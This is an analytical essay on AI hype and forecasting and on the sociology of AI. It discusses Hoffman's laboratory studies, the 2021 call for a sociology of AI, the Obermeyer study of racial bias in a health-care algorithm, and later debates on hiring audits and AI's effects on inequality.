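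Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described pressures both to exaggerate and to play down AI's prospects. Sceptics said that company laboratories answer to investors and so have a reason to over-promise. But one participant said that academics avoided talking about AGI for fear of losing funding, and others described universities as sceptical after decades of broken promises. Believers also tend to leave universities for companies. Funding may therefore influence an academic's caution as much as a company's confidence, and an outsider can't correct for the bias by listening only to people without shares in an AI firm.

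The bold claims may also have a deeper cause. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) blames the vagueness of AI's core theoretical assumptions as well as opportunism. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty can even help people raise money, because an exaggerated promise seems to settle an unknown future and pushes people to act. Hoffman watched two laboratories manage the same ambiguity on a much smaller scale.

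### Old fears and the present boom

Hoffman is equally sceptical of fears about AI. He sees a "familiar formula" of promise and dread in Bill Gates's and Stephen Hawking's worries about superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human intelligence. In Greek myth, the god Hephaestus built humans in his workshop with the help of golden assistants. Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, which popularised the word "robot", is about factory-made slaves who rebel. Hoffman thinks elites have long used such machines to work through questions of morality and domination.

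This may explain why warnings about AI sound familiar, but it doesn't show that they are false. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous depends on what it could do and whether anyone could control it, not on how long people have worried about it.

A poor forecasting record is more relevant, since it is evidence about the judgement of the people making the claims. But it is a reason to widen the range of possible dates, not to move them all later. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) points out that even leading scientists in a field have often thought an advance was decades away five years before it came. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than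 the reader had been alive. Forecasters make both mistakes, and one who corrects for only the first or only the second will probably make the other.

Armstrong and Sotala suggested why both are hard to avoid. People are fairly good at predicting when work will be finished if it needs only effort and money, such as the release of a video game, but much worse at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Their 2012 example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem like this. If human-level AI depends on such insights, forecasters' missed deadlines are a poor guide to how much longer it will take.

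The present boom is far larger than the one in expert systems. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Research has shifted along with investment. At one of the field's main annual conferences, he counted one paper with large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, in its title in 2022, and 264 in 2025. Senator describes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, a slow deflation as people learn the technology's limits, or "explosion", when the expectations come true. He puts the internet in the last group, despite its difficulties after the hype of the late 1990s, and thinks language models could end up there too. Investors can lose a great deal of money on a technology that later changes the world, so a fall in AI shares would be weak evidence about what AI can do.

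Most of the evidence in "AI's Prediction Problem" concerns timing. Papert's group allowed far too little time for an achievable goal. Senator dates the breakthrough in computer vision to 2012, 46 years after that summer. Brooks makes a similar complaint about present-day hype, arguing that it takes decades to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy. Feigenbaum and Rich, by contrast, were wrong about what was possible. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, and more time would not have made that approach work. Rich made the opposite error, dismissing learning networks because they had not worked yet.

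Funders who have to defend a budget can find it hard to tell a late result from an impossible one. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle after four years, but the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later developments.

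## The call for a sociology of AI

Hoffman's laboratory studies are about the people who build AI and the agencies and companies that pay them. In 2021 he was sixth of eight authors on an article about the people whom AI systems rank, screen and score. *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce, Smith-Doerr and colleagues, 2021) is a scoping article that maps existing research and proposes an agenda for studying AI and inequality. It reports no new experiment or survey. This account relies on the article's abstract and on Drexel University's announcement, Storz's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Requires the Guidance of Sociology*, which quotes Joyce and her Drexel colleague Susan Bell but not Hoffman.

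The authors describe two areas where sociologists have already contributed. Researchers studying the politics of algorithms, data and code look for the social choices inside apparently neutral technology. Bell's example is Google's search engine, whose results depend partly on what Google's staff decide to label as racist or sexist. Researchers studying the social shaping of AI in practice examine how organisations develop and use these systems. According to the announcement, funding and institutional setting strongly influence both, which is similar to what Hoffman had found in the two laboratories he studied.

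"Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence" criticises other disciplines for often having a "thin understanding of the social" and proposing remedies aimed at individuals. Joyce mentions engineers and ethicists who try to make AI fairer by removing personal bias and improving sensitivity training. The paper calls for more attention to social structure, meaning lasting arrangements, such as segregated housing, that can disadvantage people even when nobody involved is prejudiced. It also emphasises intersectional inequality, in which race, class and gender combine, so that a Black woman may face a disadvantage that neither Black men nor white women share. It aims for structural change, meaning changes to institutions, laws and the distribution of power.

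### How a postcode becomes information about race

Joyce uses ZIP codes, the American postcodes, to explain the main mechanism, which is that data about one thing often also contains information about another. In a segregated city, a ZIP code indicates a resident's likely race and class, though a developer may think of it as a neutral fact that applies to everyone in the same way.

Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans, leaving out race but including postcodes. People in one district defaulted more often, perhaps because they had insecure jobs and paid higher interest. The model learns that the district's postcode predicts default, and the lender starts refusing applicants who live there. Some of them would have repaid, but the lender never finds out which ones. Fewer residents can buy a home or start a business, so the district stays poor. Deleting the postcode may not help much,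 because other inputs, such as an applicant's employer or shopping habits, can carry the same information.

The lender's model only predicts, and its prediction may be accurate, so Joyce isn't quite right to say that AI systems accept such correlations as causation. The harm comes from what the lender does with the prediction. Even with a perfect forecast of default, the lender could send the most expensive loans to the poorest district, so greater accuracy alone would not solve the problem. A clinic could use the same correlation to decide which districts needed more nurses.

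### The health-care algorithm

The 2021 article also cites an algorithm that favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports this bias in a commercial program that large American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Outsiders can rarely examine such a product closely, but these researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the bias to its source.

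They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. If the scores measured need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score would have been equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker.

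To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure is more an upper benchmark than a forecast, because the researchers made the swaps using data on patients' actual health, which no program would have in advance.

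The developers had excluded race from the inputs. The bias came from the label, the outcome they trained the program to predict. Need for care is hard to measure, so they used the following year's medical costs instead. To test for bias, the researchers checked whether Black and white people with the same risk score had the same average outcomes. Their average costs were roughly the same, but their average levels of illness clearly differed.

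The two results differed because Black patients with the same number of chronic illnesses cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, childcare and work demands, as well as distrust and discrimination. Costs therefore reflected access to care as well as illness, as Joyce's argument would suggest. A patient who had received too little treatment in the past had low costs, and so got a low score and less chance of extra help.

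### Can a technical correction be enough?

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". They trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients the model ranked highest were Black, compared with 26.7 percent when it was flare-ups of chronic illness. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

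This is strong evidence that developers can remove much of a system's bias without waiting for society to change. The correction also compared well with human judgement. After doctors reviewed the scores, 19.2 percent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Choosing the same number by predicted illness would have raised this to 29.2 percent.

But a supporter of the 2021 programme could reasonably reply that, although the new label changed who came first in the queue, a patient without transport or a trusted doctor still got less treatment than an equally sick patient who had both. The new label may also contain some of the old inequality, because someone who never sees a doctor has no chronic illness on record. Joyce makes a similar point about electronic health records, which she thinks often reveal more about class and racism than about how well a treatment works.

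The correction also depended on unusual access and goodwill. Outside researchers had the data, the company chose to cooperate, and the researchers worked with it unpaid. They admit that other developers might behave differently. Technical and structural remedies are less opposed than the abstract suggests, because a law requiring such tests would be a structural change whose immediate effect would be a series of technical corrections.

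### Which changes, and by whom?

The abstract promises "avenues for structural social change" but names no reform or anyone to carry it out, beyond asking sociologists to take a leading role in shaping AI's future. An abstract has little room for such detail, but Joyce and Bell's announcement doesn't supply it either. This matters because the authors criticise other people's remedies, and readers can't compare a new label with an unnamed alternative. Their best defence is that a scoping article is meant to direct research, and that researchers should understand how a system produces inequality before they propose remedies.

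Later work on hiring is more specific. In *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 212 publications and proposed a "chain of responsibility". Employers would audit their systems and involve other people in the design, lawyers would help policymakers write rules that keep up with the technology, and campaign groups would educate job seekers and put pressure on employers and developers.

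They also compare existing laws. American applicants usually have to complain after the event, often without knowing that an algorithm assessed them. New York City's 2023 law requires employers to notify applicants, arrange annual audits and publish the results, though critics doubt that the auditors are independent enough. The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts more of the burden on employers by requiring risk assessment and human oversight in hiring.

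These are at least specific changes that identifiable people can make. However, voluntary audits are a modest form of structural change, and Hughes and colleagues accept that some employers won't adopt responsible practices. The hospital study also gives a reason to doubt human oversight, because doctors there were free to depart from the scores but corrected only a small part of the bias.

### Is the charge against other disciplines fair?

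The hiring review gives the charge some support. Hughes and colleagues found that computing researchers usually treat bias as an error in data or algorithms that they can measure and correct, and pay little attention to how particular employers work. Management researchers often present AI as a cure for recruiters' prejudices, which makes inequality look like a fault in individual minds. Developers have also widely adopted the four-fifths rule from American employment law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's.

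Such a rule can miss intersectional inequality. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for a job, and a program selects 60 percent of the Black men, 30 percent of the Black women, 40 percent of the white men and 60 percent of the white women. The overall rate is 45 percent for both Black applicants and women, and 50 percent for both white applicants and men. Both ratios are 90 percent, so the program passes comfortably, even though it selects Black women at half the rate of Black men or white women. Someone who had thought about intersectional inequality would know to check the four groups separately, and a computer scientist could then do it in minutes.

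The charge is too broad if it applies to whole disciplines. Hughes and colleagues also found computing researchers who argue that algorithms cannot remove biases nobody has identified, and others who want fairer procedures for developing and using AI. The four reviewers are also social scientists who say they began from the view that inequality is structural, so they are not neutral judges.

The hospital study is an even better counterexample, because a sociologist would struggle to call its understanding of the social thin. The researchers worked in public health, medicine and a business school, and the journal *Science* published the study under economics. They explained the cost gap by poverty, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust that some researchers trace to the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. They also acknowledged that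 their racial categories kept them from studying overlapping racial and ethnic identities.

The abstract does say only that other approaches "often" have this fault, and Obermeyer and colleagues did settle on a technical remedy despite their understanding of inequality. But this means the abstract combines two separate complaints, one about how well researchers understand inequality and one about how much they propose to change. Researchers who understand the causes well may still choose to change a label because they can do it this year.

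### A loose definition and a growing field

Joyce thinks AI is appealing partly because it has no settled definition. The word's "expansive, yet unspecified meaning" lets promoters promise benefits without evidence. Researchers more often say "machine learning", while companies and institutes prefer "AI" when they address the public. Because the word is so broad, a company can use one system's prestige to sell another. Hype can also be specific, though, and several of the failed predictions in Hoffman's essay on hype came with dates. The broad meaning of "AI" also causes trouble for sociologists, because the word covers both a hospital's cost forecast and a chatbot, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

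Hoffman and colleagues published a follow-up, *Five Big Ideas About AI*, in 2022. In the abstract, they again stress structural and intersectional inequalities and present the five ideas as what makes the sociology of AI distinctive, but they do not list the ideas.

*A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce and Cruz, 2024) introduces a special collection of articles in *Socius*. According to its abstract, the contributors treat AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. The editors want sociologists to examine AI hype, study how AI and social life affect each other, and identify routes to structural change. The American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology (SKAT) lists articles on digital psychiatry, machine learning in health care and AI policy. Some contributors also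 consider AI as a research tool. One article compares two commercial facial recognition programs with human coding of the same kind of images.

Erbay and Joyce saw a gap in research on how people make AI. To help fill it, they interviewed 20 engineers who worked on AI for music, 15 of them academics, for up to an hour each. They concluded that such systems recreate values central to capitalism and imperialism. Interviews like these can show how engineers justify their decisions, but a conclusion about imperialism needs much more evidence. Hoffman's long observation was better suited to studying how people make AI.

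### Disagreements since 2025

Many sociologists now study AI, but Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, describe the recent literature as fragmented and "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet share a basic framework. They agree with the 2021 paper that racism is more than a technical glitch, but they also want to move beyond bias and study AI as a participant in communication and collective memory. This would make inequality one theme among several.

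The 2021 paper's question, when and how AI makes inequalities more durable, also leaves little room for cases where AI reduces them. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, asks under what conditions algorithms deepen social divisions and under what conditions people might design them to do the opposite. Nelson, who was acting head of the White House science office under President Biden, is just as worried about inequality. Her question is better because the answer can differ between two versions of the same program, as it did at the hospital.

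Language models may also have mixed effects. Their developers ask people to judge the models' outputs and then use those judgements to adjust the models, a process called fine-tuning. In *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), Zajko argues from developers' documentation that fine-tuning reproduces some social hierarchies while reshaping or flattening others, and that commercial motives matter most. The article cites both the 2021 programme and Hoffman's study of nimble knowledge production. Zajko's argument fits the programme's emphasis on institutions but conflicts with Joyce's remark that AI systems simply replicate existing inequalities. Company documents mainly show what developers intend, so researchers would have to test the models to find out which hierarchies the models flatten.

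People can also treat AI users unequally when the model itself has no bias. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, hypothesise a vicious circle but collected no data of their own. In this circle, workers who expect others to doubt their competence use AI to polish their writing. Colleagues then suspect them of using it and doubt them even more, but see the same behaviour in a higher-status worker as normal. Dupree and Liang cite evidence that Black students face false accusations of AI plagiarism at more than double the rate for white students. They also cite a survey in which 57 percent of employees disguised their use of AI, but this figure covers workers in general, so it cannot show that marginalised workers do so more. Their proposed remedies include clear rules and regular audits of whom managers ask for proof of authorship, neither of which a better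 algorithm would provide.

Researchers disagree about what drives the spread of AI. Benjamin Shestakofsky, one of the 2021 authors, and Devika Narayan emphasise venture capital and the power of the largest technology companies. Omnia's *The Social Structures That Shape AI* reports that they also draw attention to low-paid workers in countries such as India and the Philippines who label data and screen out harmful content.

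Atkinson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategy in the British Economic Field*, thinks existing theories explain the spread of AI badly. He argues that Marxists reduce it to exploitation or ideology, although many business owners sincerely believe in their products or just want to keep up with rivals. STS researchers describe how people make AI but say less about why businesses adopt it. That criticism partly applies to Hoffman, who watched companies consider a laboratory's products but did so from the laboratory's side.

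Atkinson prefers the theory of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw business as a "field" in which firms compete for recognition as well as money. Using a survey of more than 2,000 British businesses, he found that dominant firms had led the adoption of AI and that lesser firms seemed likely to imitate them. This is useful evidence that AI may preserve inequality between companies, a subject the 2021 abstract does not mention. It is weaker evidence for Bourdieu's theory, because large firms also have more money to spend on new technology, and a rival theory, neo-institutionalism, already predicts that weaker organisations will copy stronger ones. Interviews with the managers who approved the purchases would better show whether they wanted recognition, profit or simply what their competitors had.
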